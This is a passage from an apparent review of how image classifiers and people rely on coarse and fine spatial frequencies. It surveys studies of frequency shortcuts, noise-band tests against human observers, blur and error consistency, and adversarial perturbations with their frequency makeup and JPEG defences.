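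Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim for fine detail. They agree that networks base most decisions on coarse features, and one of their networks recognised 115 ImageNet classes with more than 70 per cent accuracy from waves of up to 30 cycles. But they argue that fine features determine the label when the two conflict. Their main example is six spider classes. The networks labelled all of these spiders as the same class from coarse images, then moved to the correct classes as finer detail returned.

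Restoring detail in this example brings each picture closer to the original photograph, the kind of image the networks had trained on, so one would expect the networks to give the correct answer in the end. People also need to see the finer markings to tell similar spiders apart.

### Frequency shortcuts

A network may also rely on a small set of waves scattered across the spectrum, some coarse and some fine. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues call such a set a frequency shortcut when the network uses it to recognise a particular class and largely ignores the object's other features.

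They began with four classes of artificial images. One class contained waves from a single frequency band, and the others contained waves from several bands. ResNet-18 learned the single-band class first, even when its band was the highest of the four. They concluded that a network first learns whatever separates the classes most easily, whether coarse or fine. This is probably true, but images made only of the finest waves also lack coarse contrast, and the network may have recognised them by that lack.

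They then used photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Pictures of zebras have more energy than the others at middle and high frequencies, and pictures of hummingbirds have less at nearly every frequency. The network learned both classes early. To look for shortcuts, the researchers removed one frequency at a time from the images of a class and recorded how much the loss rose. They then kept only the 5 per cent of frequencies whose removal had raised the loss most. ResNet-18 still recognised 80 per cent of the zebras from these frequencies, but it also labelled 12 per cent of the other images as zebras.

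The false alarms make some of these results hard to interpret. A ResNet-18 trained with extra images in artificial textures recognised 98 per cent of Siamese cats from 5 per cent of the frequencies, but it also labelled 55 per cent of all other images "Siamese cat". It may have learned a shortcut for Siamese cats, or it may give that label to most strange-looking pictures.

The zebra shortcut is easier to understand because it relies on stripes, which people can see but do not treat as sufficient evidence of a zebra. The network classified a picture of a person in zebra-patterned clothes as "zebra" with high confidence. The researchers also tested it on paintings, toys and sketches of horses, counting "zebra", the closest of its ten classes, as the right answer. It gave that answer only 3 per cent of the time. They attribute this to the network's neglect of shape, but a person might also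 hesitate to call a horse a zebra.

Searching all thousand ImageNet classes in this way would have taken nearly a year for a single network. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, cut this to about nine days. They divide the spectrum into large patches, try many random selections of 60 per cent of the patches, and keep the selections that give the lowest loss. They then repeat this with smaller patches inside those selections. After six rounds, about 5 per cent of the spectrum is left (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047).

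Testing whole sets of frequencies also finds shortcuts that the older method misses, because some frequencies are useful only in combination. Failing to find a shortcut is therefore weak evidence that none exists. On the ten-class dataset, the new method found strong shortcuts for six classes, while the older method found them for two. For airliners, the network's success rate on the filtered images was 88 per cent with the frequencies chosen by the new method and 8 per cent with those chosen by the older one.

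On the full ImageNet, both convolutional networks and transformers had shortcuts, which mostly corresponded to textures. The strongest was for window screens. ResNet-18 recognised 66 per cent of them in whole photographs and 94 per cent when only the selected frequencies remained, so the rest of the picture reduced its accuracy.

Such shortcuts can be useful. On ordinary photographs, and on photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects, the networks generally did better on classes with shortcuts than on other classes. On cartoons, paintings and toys, which have different textures, they did worse on the shortcut classes. The network with the most shortcuts, a compact transformer called CCT, was about as accurate as ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs but more accurate on the corrupted ones (58 per cent against 49).

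These comparisons do not prove that the shortcuts caused the differences. Classes with a distinctive texture may be easier to recognise in any photograph, and CCT differs from ResNet-50 in many other ways. The criterion also counts only how many images of a class the network still recognises after filtering, and not how many other images it mistakes for that class. It therefore cannot distinguish a network that identifies window screens from the remaining frequencies from one that labels every filtered image a window screen.

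### Transformers and vision-language models

Shortcuts can carry over from one network design to another. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues tested ViT-B, a vision transformer, on images containing only the frequencies that mattered most to one of their ResNet-18 networks, which was trained on the same ten classes. ViT-B recognised 92 per cent of the container ships, but it also labelled about a quarter of the other images as container ships. For Siamese cats, the figures were 82 per cent and about a fifth. This suggests that shortcuts come largely from the data.

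It is less clear whether transformers share the general preference for low frequencies. The several transformers in Zhang and colleagues' filter tests failed without the lowest frequencies, just as the convolutional networks did. But the filtered images were equally unfamiliar to the transformers, which could also explain the failures. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) leaves the question open but speculates that transformers have a weaker spectral bias because every patch can use information from the whole image from the start.

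Studies of transformers have found fine variation both weakening and growing from layer to layer. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier work in which self-attention, the step that combines information from different patches, acts as a low-pass filter and weakens fine variation with each layer. *Spec$^2$R* (2026) reports the opposite trend in DeiT-III, a transformer trained with labels, where high-frequency variation between patches grows through the layers. In DINO, which trains without labels, the patches follow the outlines of objects more and more closely. Self-attention could weaken fine variation even in a transformer where it grows overall, because transformers have other steps too. *Spec$^2$R* reports that retraining some of those other steps made DeiT-III's patches follow objects again.

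But "high frequency" here has yet another meaning, which is fast variation from one patch to the next. A picture 224 pixels wide, cut into patches 16 pixels wide, has 14 patches from edge to edge, so the fastest variation between patches is 7 cycles per image, which would count as very coarse in the picture itself. We therefore cannot tell from noisy variation between patches whether the transformer uses fine detail in the pixels.

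There is even less evidence on models that answer questions about pictures. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) estimates their contrast sensitivity curves from their answers, averaged over several wordings of the question. The curves differed widely. Some peaked at middle frequencies, as the human curve does, while others were flat or went steadily in one direction. Most of the mismatch with people came from lower sensitivity to coarse patterns, and some models were more sensitive than people to fine ones. A model has no viewing distance, so the researchers had to assume one to compare the curves in cycles per degree. The test also measures only whether a model reports a faint pattern when asked, and the model may use quite different detail to name the object in a photograph.

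## People and classifiers tested on the same filtered images

Testing a network on filtered images shows which frequencies it needs, but people might need the same ones. To find out, researchers have to show people and networks the same filtered images and compare their answers.

### Noise in one band at a time

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, use a method from hearing research. They add noise to one band of spatial frequencies at a time and measure how much an observer can tolerate before failing to recognise the object. If a little noise in a band impairs recognition, the observer relies on that band.

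The researchers took about 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, boat and clock. They turned the pictures grey and cut their contrast to a fifth to leave room for strong noise. They used seven noise bands, each one octave wide, with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Fourteen people classified the pictures online, with unlimited time for each, and 76 networks classified the same pictures. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50 per cent, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven results. The width of this curve at half its height is their measure of the band an observer relies on.

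The human band was 1.0 octave wide and centred near 40 cycles per image, so it ran from about 28 to 56 cycles. The networks' bands were between 2.3 and 6.0 octaves wide. ResNet-50's band had almost the same centre as the human one, but its fitted curve was about 4 octaves wide. The curve extended from about 10 cycles to beyond 112, the highest frequency a 224-pixel image can contain.

The human figure is less exact than it looks, because the method could hardly have found a much narrower band. The noise bands were themselves an octave wide, and the fitted human curve is practically zero in all but the two bands centred at 28 and 56 cycles. When the researchers fitted a curve to each person separately, the average width was 1.43 octaves (standard deviation 0.54), still well below that of the narrowest network.

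### Visible but unused

Strong noise at 7 cycles per image looks like a layer of cloudy blotches. People could easily see it, but they still recognised the objects. The test measures whether noise interferes with recognition, not whether people can see it. The human band therefore excludes coarse frequencies that people could see but didn't need for this task.

The result for fine noise is harder to interpret. The noise may have been harmless because people ignored it or because they didn't see it, and we can't tell which because participants used their own screens at whatever distance they liked. If the picture was 6 degrees wide, noise at 112 cycles per image was at 19 cycles per degree (cpd), which is coarse enough to see when the contrast is strong. If the picture was 3 degrees wide, the noise was at 37 cpd, and some of it may have been too faint to notice.

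### The link with shape bias

Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when an image's shape and texture point to different classes, as in a test picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape almost every time, while most of the 76 networks chose it only 10 to 20 per cent of the time.

Networks with narrower bands tended to have more shape bias. The band's width accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in shape bias between networks, and width, centre and sensitivity to noise together accounted for 51 per cent. But the networks also differed in many other ways. Those with the most shape bias were vision transformers and very large convolutional networks, so design or scale could have produced both the narrower band and the shape bias.

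A better-controlled comparison used copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in how much training against attacks they had received. More of this training made the networks harder to fool, but it also widened their bands, moving them further from the human band. A network can therefore become more robust while its band widens, though this doesn't rule out Subramanian and colleagues' suggestion that narrower bands might make networks more robust.

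### Only coarse or only fine content

Removing part of a picture tests what an observer can do with the rest. In *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*, De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021) showed 14 people 576 photographs of animals or vehicles for 0.8 seconds each. The pictures were nearly 15 degrees wide. The researchers had removed varying amounts of fine content from some and coarse content from others, then stretched the brightness of each picture to the full range. Four convolutional networks, trained to tell animals from vehicles on unfiltered photographs, classified the same pictures.

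The table shows the most filtering at which each observer was still right 80 per cent of the time. The paper prints these thresholds without a unit, but they match its filter settings if read as powers of two, so the table converts them to cycles per image on that basis. Each figure is the frequency at which the filter removes a wave completely. The filter fades in over three octaves, so it also weakened many of the remaining waves.

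| Observer | Coarse only: highest frequency needed | Fine only: everything below this can go | Coarse only, whitened | Fine only, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 65 | not tested | not tested |
| DenseNet-201 | 18 | 13 | 24 | 38 |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 11 | 34 | 38 |
| VGG-16 | 21 | 14 | 25 | 36 |
| AlexNet | 35 | 11 | 83 | 22 |

People did better than the networks on both kinds of picture, and the difference was much larger when only fine detail remained. People could recognise an animal or vehicle with everything below 65 cycles per image removed, while the networks needed content down to 11 or 14 cycles. In one of the fine-only conditions, people and networks agreed on individual pictures less often than expected from their accuracies alone.

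This result shows that people can make good use of fine detail when they have nothing else. It is much weaker evidence about what networks use in ordinary photographs, because the networks had never trained on filtered pictures, whereas people have seen plenty of line drawings, which fine-only pictures resemble. So networks may still depend on detail people overlook, even though the result seems to contradict that idea.

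De Cesarei and colleagues then whitened all the pictures, which strengthens the fine waves, before adapting and testing the networks. The early stages of human vision may do something similar. The networks then did much better on fine-only pictures and somewhat worse on coarse-only ones. The researchers report that the networks' weakness with fine detail disappeared, though the best network still needed waves down to 38 cycles, whereas people needed them only down to 65. Whitening may also have helped because whitened pictures resemble fine-only ones, so the networks had trained on something similar.

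People in this experiment could tell animals from vehicles in images with nothing above 11 cycles per image, far below the band of 28 to 56 cycles found in the noise test. This task was easier than choosing among 16 categories, and the pictures had much more contrast. Even so, the result shows that people can recognise some things without the frequencies in that band. The frequencies they depend on may vary with the task.

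### Counting shared mistakes

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures how far they err on the same ones, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right 80 per cent of the time. By chance, both would be right on 64 per cent of the pictures and both wrong on 4 per cent, so the expected agreement is 68 per cent. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, κ is the excess over chance, 0.16, divided by the largest possible excess, 0.32, which gives 0.5. A κ of zero means they agree no more often than expected by chance.

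The model-vs-human benchmark, which Geirhos and colleagues published in 2021, uses this measure. It contains nearly 12,000 pictures from 16 categories, including silhouettes, sketches and photographs with noise or altered colours. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, immediately followed by a noise pattern that cut short further processing, and then chose a category.

### Blurring the pictures for a finished model

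In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) used this benchmark to test a simple change, blurring the pictures before giving them to a model. They used OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large vision transformer trained to match pictures with captions, without changing its parameters. The model classified each picture by comparing it with phrases that named the 16 categories. The researchers then compared its answers with those of the people who had seen the unblurred versions.

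| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, no filter | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, using a bell-shaped set of weights with a standard deviation σ of 2.5 pixels. It multiplies a wave of f cycles per pixel by

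exp(−2π²σ²f²)

so in a picture 224 pixels wide it halves a wave of about 17 cycles per image and leaves only 2 per cent of a wave of 40 cycles. Stronger blur kept raising the shape bias, but error consistency peaked near this setting and then fell. Almost all the other models the researchers tried, convolutional networks as well as transformers, also became more like people with some blur.

Blur is only one possible filter, so the researchers used a training procedure to find the best one. They first worked out which pictures an ideal imitator of the human participants would get right or wrong. The procedure then adjusted the strength of each wave until OpenCLIP's right and wrong answers matched the imitator's as closely as possible. The resulting filter kept mainly the low frequencies.

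That outcome is weaker evidence than it seems. The filter had 12,544 adjustable values, more than there were pictures, and the researchers tested it on the same pictures they had used for training. To limit overfitting, they added a penalty that pushed every value towards zero. Fine waves in photographs are weak, so the penalty probably suppresses them more than coarse ones, which would favour a low-pass filter. But the plain blur did nearly as well without such training (0.37 against 0.38), so the main finding doesn't depend on the learned filter.

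Wolff and colleagues also filtered the pictures with the human contrast sensitivity function, calculated for a 200-millisecond view. This gave an error consistency of 0.365, statistically no different from the result with the best blur. They conclude that blur works because it gives the model roughly what the visual cortex receives after the eye and the first nerve cells have weakened the fine detail.

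### Agreement and accuracy pull apart

The blurred model was more like people but less accurate, and to some extent this is unavoidable. A model that never makes a mistake agrees with a person as often as that person is right. The agreement expected by chance is the same, so κ is zero however the model works. According to Wolff and colleagues, the highest possible error consistency on this benchmark is 0.674, and only a classifier that is right 67 per cent of the time can reach it. This is higher than the 0.43 that people reach with one another, because an ideal imitator could get right only the pictures that most people get right.

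Blur probably did not help merely by bringing the model's accuracy down to the human level. Imagen's accuracy was already close to that of people, but its error consistency was only 0.31. Filters that removed the coarse waves also lowered accuracy, sometimes drastically, and produced low error consistency. The overall accuracy gap, between 78 and 72 per cent, would still allow an error consistency (κ) of up to about 0.84, although the ceiling is lower in parts of the benchmark where the gap is wider.

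Wolff and colleagues go further and argue that any machine more accurate than people must use features that people do not. This doesn't follow, because a machine could use the same features and make fewer mistakes, especially when the people had only a fifth of a second. In this case, though, the six points of accuracy lost to the blur must have come from useful detail that the blur removed.

### The rival account of Imagen

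In 2023, Jaini and colleagues turned Imagen, a system that generates pictures from text, into a classifier and found that its errors were more like people's than those of any earlier model. They suggested that this came from learning to generate pictures, or from the noise that such models learn to remove. According to some theories of human vision, the brain also interprets a scene by predicting what it should look like, so the result appeared to support those theories.

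But Imagen first shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes all spatial frequencies above 32 cycles per image horizontally or vertically. When Wolff and colleagues shrank OpenCLIP's pictures in the same way, its error consistency rose to 0.35, higher than Imagen's. They also point out that Jaini and colleagues had trained a ResNet-50 with the kind of noise Imagen learns from, and that this training gave it a shape bias of 0.78. An ordinary ResNet-101 reached 0.80 when the only change was to blur the test pictures.

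These comparisons show that a model can make human-like errors without generating pictures. They don't prove that shrinking fully explains Imagen's human-like errors, since nobody tested Imagen on full-sized pictures. Imagen's shape bias of 0.99 is also higher than the 0.91 that shrinking gave OpenCLIP, so its training may have contributed.

### A fifth of a second, three degrees wide

The blur that best matched people nearly removes the band of 28 to 56 cycles per image, which people relied on in the noise test. Wolff and colleagues regard the two studies as consistent because in both a narrower range of frequencies goes with more human-like behaviour, but that range covers different frequencies in each study.

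The viewing conditions may explain much of this. In the benchmark the pictures were 3 degrees wide, so the centre of the noise-test band would lie at 13 cpd. Legge's experiments with gratings showed that people see patterns this fine less well in a short glimpse, and a noise pattern followed each picture, so they could not look again. The people in the noise test could look for as long as they liked, and the pictures were probably larger. If viewing conditions do explain the difference, the best filter for a model depends on how long the people it imitates had to look. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing times. They expect these would make the comparison difficult, because people would make fewer mistakes and more of those would be lapses of attention.

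The benchmark also can't show whether people failed to see the fine detail in 200 milliseconds or saw it and went by the shape. Wolff and colleagues favour the first explanation because the contrast sensitivity function worked so well as a filter. But that function describes the faintest patterns people can detect. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, cite Georgeson and Sullivan's finding that patterns well above the threshold appear to have the same contrast whatever their frequency. Much of the fine detail in a photograph may therefore look stronger to a person than it does after filtering, so the filter could reproduce people's mistakes without reproducing what they see.

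### Contrast sensitivity inside networks

Cai and colleagues measured the sensitivity of 45 models directly, using the kinds of pattern that vision scientists use. They gave each model a plain grey picture and the same picture with a faint patch of stripes. The model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the angle between the two lists measures how differently the model represents the two pictures. If a model had the human sensitivity curve, patterns that people can only just detect would all produce the same small angle, whatever their frequency.

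None of the models behaved like this. DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled pictures, responded best to middle frequencies, as people do, but its sensitivity curve did not match theirs. OpenCLIP's sensitivity varied erratically between frequencies. The models' results were closest to people's on masking. As pictures got dimmer, all the models lost sensitivity faster than people do, perhaps because their training photographs contained few dark areas.

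Wolff and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner, which reported a much closer match, with networks having a contrast sensitivity function like that of people with unlimited viewing time. If so, a network already matches a person who has plenty of time to look, and blur only compensates for brief viewing. The erratic results for OpenCLIP, the kind of model that benefited most from blur, make this doubtful.

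Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Cai and colleagues criticise earlier studies for training an extra classifier on top of a finished network to compare contrasts, because this training may bias the result. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* avoids the extra classifier and plots how strongly the last layer responds to noise of different frequencies, all at the same low contrast. The resulting curve would match a curve of thresholds only if responses grew with contrast in the same way at every frequency.

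Networks can also come to follow Weber's law without being trained to. In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) compared the distances between pictures inside VGG-16. Weber's law holds there if the distance depends on the relative size of a change. It held in the network trained to classify objects but not in one with random parameters, so it must come from training. They count it among the relations between features of objects, so it should not be read as a just-noticeable difference for brightness.

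### The same sensitivity, a different use

Suppose a person and a network have the same contrast sensitivity curve, and both can detect coarse stripes at a contrast of 0.5 per cent and fine stripes at 5 per cent. A fine pattern in an animal's fur with 20 per cent contrast is then four times the threshold for both of them. The network may give this pattern a large weight because it separated two classes well in the training pictures, while the person goes by the animal's outline. The curve describes which patterns an observer can detect, but how the observer uses them depends on later steps.

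The trained VGG-16 is a real example of such a partial match. Jacob and colleagues found that it followed Weber's law, a basic property of human vision, but lacked the global advantage effect, people's tendency to take in the overall shape of a pattern before its small parts.

A threshold also means something different for a network. Ordinary classifiers have none of the random nerve activity that hides faint patterns from people, so even a tiny change in the pixels can produce a small but exactly repeatable change in the output. Researchers must therefore decide how large a change counts as detection. Cai and colleagues had to feed their models fractional pixel values, because the steps between ordinary pixel levels are often larger than the contrasts people can detect. Even when a network responds weakly to a pattern, as a person does, its later layers may still receive enough of the pattern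 to amplify it.

### Training with blur

Infants see only coarse patterns at first, and some researchers have proposed that this helps them learn to recognise objects. Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, trained MobileNet in a similar way. They prepared four blurred versions of the ImageNet photographs, with cut-offs at 6, 18, 30 and 48 cycles per image. One copy of the network started with the blurriest set and moved to a sharper one every 100 epochs. A second copy did the same but kept some of the earlier, blurrier pictures at every stage, so half of its pictures were still blurred at the end. A third copy trained only on sharp pictures.

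Starting with blur was not enough. When the first network moved on to the second set, its accuracy on the blurriest pictures dropped to zero almost at once. The second network kept its ability, though at a price:

| Training | Up to 6 cycles | Up to 18 | Up to 30 | Up to 48 | Sharp pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp pictures only | 0% | 21% | 36% | 48% | 60% |
| Blurred pictures kept throughout | 32% | 48% | 50% | 51% | 51% |

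The researchers also gave 28 people an easier version of the task, with ten categories and each picture shown for 150 milliseconds. On the blurriest pictures, people were almost three times as accurate as the network trained only on sharp ones. The network whose training kept the blurred pictures did slightly better than people, but it had trained on many of them, while the participants had no practice with blur. In another test, with hybrid pictures, only this network responded clearly to changes in both the coarse and the fine part. On two sets of ordinary pictures, the three networks' internal responses did not differ reliably.

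Training with blur has so far increased agreement with people less than blurring the test pictures has. According to Wolff and colleagues, the blur-trained networks that Jang and Tong described in 2024 had slightly higher error consistency than ordinary ones but stayed well below 0.2. The comparison is not quite fair, since OpenCLIP is a very large model that scored 0.28 even on unblurred pictures. Another plausible reason for the difference is that a network trained on both blurred and sharp pictures can recognise objects without fine detail but can still use that detail when it is present.

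## Small perturbations that change a classifier's answer

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to alter a classifier's answer. In the best-known example, a network labels a picture of a panda "gibbon" after the change, although people still see a panda. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the change in that example is smaller than one step in pixel value, so an ordinary image file could not store it.

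A change to an image can be hard to see because its detail is fine, because it is faint, or because texture hides it. Many researchers have concluded from such examples that perturbations consist of fine detail, but checking this requires measuring their frequencies separately.

### How to compute a perturbation

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the picture to raise it:

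maximise l(f(x + δ; θ), y), with no value in δ larger than ε

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the size limit. To get one particular wrong answer, an attacker lowers the loss for that class instead. The simplest method calculates how the loss changes with each pixel value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Stronger methods take many smaller steps and recalculate after each one.

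Such small changes work because they all move the classifier's score in the same direction. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights that all have size w but differ in sign. The computed change, which shifts each value by ε, alters the score by ε × w × n. With random shifts of the same size, the effects mostly cancel out, and the score typically changes by only ε × w × √n. So the computed change is √n times as effective, which is 55 times for a CIFAR-10 picture and nearly 390 times for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. For very small changes, a real network behaves much like a weighted sum.

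The usual limit applies to each pixel value separately. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) allows changes of up to eight levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. A 2017 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, allowed 16. Other researchers limit the L2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture by eight levels gives an L2 norm of about 12.

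### Why a pixel limit is a poor measure of visibility

Neither kind of limit depends on how fine the change is or on the texture around it, although both fineness and texture affect whether people see the change. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*. They judged a perturbation imperceptible even at 32 levels when it could contain waves of any length, but they could see one restricted to coarse waves at 16 levels. The objects were still easy to recognise.

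Maiya and colleagues, by contrast, describe low-frequency perturbations of ImageNet pictures as imperceptible. Their limit on perturbation size was a quarter as large, so the two reports are compatible. Both rely on example pictures rather than tests with observers.

A pixel limit can also exclude changes that hardly anyone would notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes the values along sharp edges by far more than eight levels, but most people would see no difference.

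Elsayed and colleagues stress that any input designed to cause a mistake counts as an adversarial example, even if people can see the change.

### Features that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many perturbations work by changing patterns that predict the label in ordinary pictures. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. For two classes with labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero after an attacker changes every picture as harmfully as the limit allows. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

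Suppose two classes differ in two independent measurements, a and b. Measurement a is a broad difference in brightness that averages +40 levels in one class and −40 in the other, with a standard deviation of 40. Measurement b is the strength of a faint pattern that averages +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Let y be +1 for the first class and −1 for the second. An attacker who can change each measurement by 2 levels can lower the average of y × a only from 40 to 38, but can lower the average of y × b from 1 to −1. On average, b then indicates the wrong class, so it is non-robust.

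If both measurements follow bell curves, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its average divided by its squared standard deviation. The weights are 0.025 for a and 4 for b.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses both measurements | 99% | 9% |
| Uses only the broad difference, a | 84% | 83% |

A classifier trained only for accuracy therefore puts most of its weight on the measurement that is easiest to reverse. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a more general case, in which training against attacks has the same effect as treating each measurement as more variable than it is. This reduces the weight on measurements like b the most.

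Under their definition, a feature is non-robust if a change within the chosen limit can reverse its link with the label. The definition does not mention frequency or human vision, so a non-robust feature may be coarse or fine, and people may be able to see it.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To test whether non-robust features predict the label, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels looked wrong to people. They chose a different class for each picture, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They describe the altered pictures as nearly indistinguishable from the originals. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels.

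In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, a fixed rule gave all pictures of one class the same wrong label. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
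| Perturbed pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The fixed rule is the harder test because, if all dogs are labelled "cat" during training, a network that learns what dogs look like will classify every ordinary dog as a cat. The new networks still often gave the right answer, so they must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in ordinary pictures.

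Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, starting from a network trained to resist attacks. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and changed it until the network's last internal layer responded to both in nearly the same way. They gave the changed picture the training picture's label. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these changed pictures was fairly accurate and withstood attacks reasonably well. When they used an ordinary network to make the pictures, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training data can therefore make a network robust or fragile, even when the training method stays the same.

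Non-robust features could also explain why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar pictures probably learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on mislabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures.

These experiments show that a classifier can reach fair accuracy with only patterns that people do not use. No human observers took part, so the experiments did not test whether people can see those patterns.

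### Replies and later objections

The journal *Distill* published several replies in 2019, and Ilyas and colleagues address three of the points in their paper.

Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary pictures. So at least some adversarial examples do not come from non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one cause, and that networks will stay vulnerable as long as nothing discourages them from using such features. They add that Nakkiran designed his perturbations not to transfer between networks, which fits their explanation of transfer.

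Gabriel Goh suspected that the perturbations also slightly changed robust features, and that the new networks might have learned from those. He found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy when the new classes were random. This explanation is much less likely for the results with the fixed rule, where the robust features mostly pointed to the wrong class.

Goh also noticed that the definition is too broad. If we add a useless but easily changed measurement to a robust feature, the sum still predicts the label, and an attacker can reverse the sum by changing the useless part. Ilyas and colleagues agree, but answer that such features can't explain their results, because perturbing the useless part would not teach a new network anything about ordinary pictures.

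*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. It argues that if they are as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. This standard is stricter than the original one, which required only that the features help predict the labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that change non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of trained weights.

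*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues instead that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, people see much of what the network uses, but they do not let a few whiskers outweigh the rest of the animal.

### Are perturbations made of fine detail?

Maiya and colleagues trace the belief that perturbations are high-frequency to the observations that people could hardly see them and that blurring or compressing the picture seemed to remove them. Many of the early experiments also used CIFAR-10, which turns out to be an unusual dataset.

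Researchers measured how strongly a network's output responds to each wave pattern in a perturbation. For ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, the response was strongest at high frequencies and moved to lower ones after training against attacks. For ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection drawn from it, the response was already concentrated at low and middle frequencies before such training. They found similar patterns with other network designs, image sizes and kinds of attack, and concluded that the frequencies a network responds to most strongly depend on the dataset.

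In another experiment, they trained networks on pictures with some of the waves randomly removed. They numbered the 64 patterns of an 8 by 8 block from coarse to fine, as JPEG does. Removing 90 per cent of the coarsest quarter lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent on CIFAR-10, 10 per cent on Tiny ImageNet and 35 per cent on ImageNet. Removing nearly all of the finest quarter had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10.

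The number of cycles per image that each band represents depends on the size of the picture. Four half-cycles across a block, near the top of the coarsest quarter, correspond to 8 cycles per image in a CIFAR-10 picture and 56 in a picture 224 pixels wide. Picture size may therefore explain some of the difference between the datasets, although the similar results at other image sizes suggest that it does not explain all of it.

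*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds that the frequencies of a perturbation depend on both the dataset and the model's frequency bias. When a model relied more on low frequencies, the perturbations against it were also more concentrated there.

Sharma and colleagues show that coarse perturbations can even be the more effective kind. They attacked networks using pictures 299 pixels wide and restricted the perturbations to chosen groups of waves. One group contained only waves of up to about 64 cycles per image in each direction, 18 per cent of the total. Perturbations from this group were often more successful than unrestricted ones against networks trained to withstand attacks, and about as successful against these networks as against ordinary ones. The defence that won the 2017 competition used a trained program to remove noise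 from each picture before classification, but it gave no protection against these perturbations.

Training against attacks may have produced this weakness. It teaches a network to withstand the perturbations that the training procedure finds, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that these rarely lie in the coarse waves. Coarse perturbations had no such advantage against networks without defences. On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to coarse waves made it weaker. A network trained against attacks misclassified 54.6 per cent of pictures when the attack could use all waves, and 26.5 per cent when it could use only waves of less than 2 cycles per image. The network misclassified 12.9 per cent of unaltered pictures, so even these very coarse waves had some effect.

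### JPEG as a defence

JPEG can remove a perturbation because it rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of the quantisation step. If a perturbation changes every pixel by eight levels, up or down at random, the strength of each wave in a block typically changes by about 8 units. The printed table has steps of around 100 for many of the finest waves, so most of this change rounds to zero. Storing colour at reduced resolution also removes some fine colour changes.

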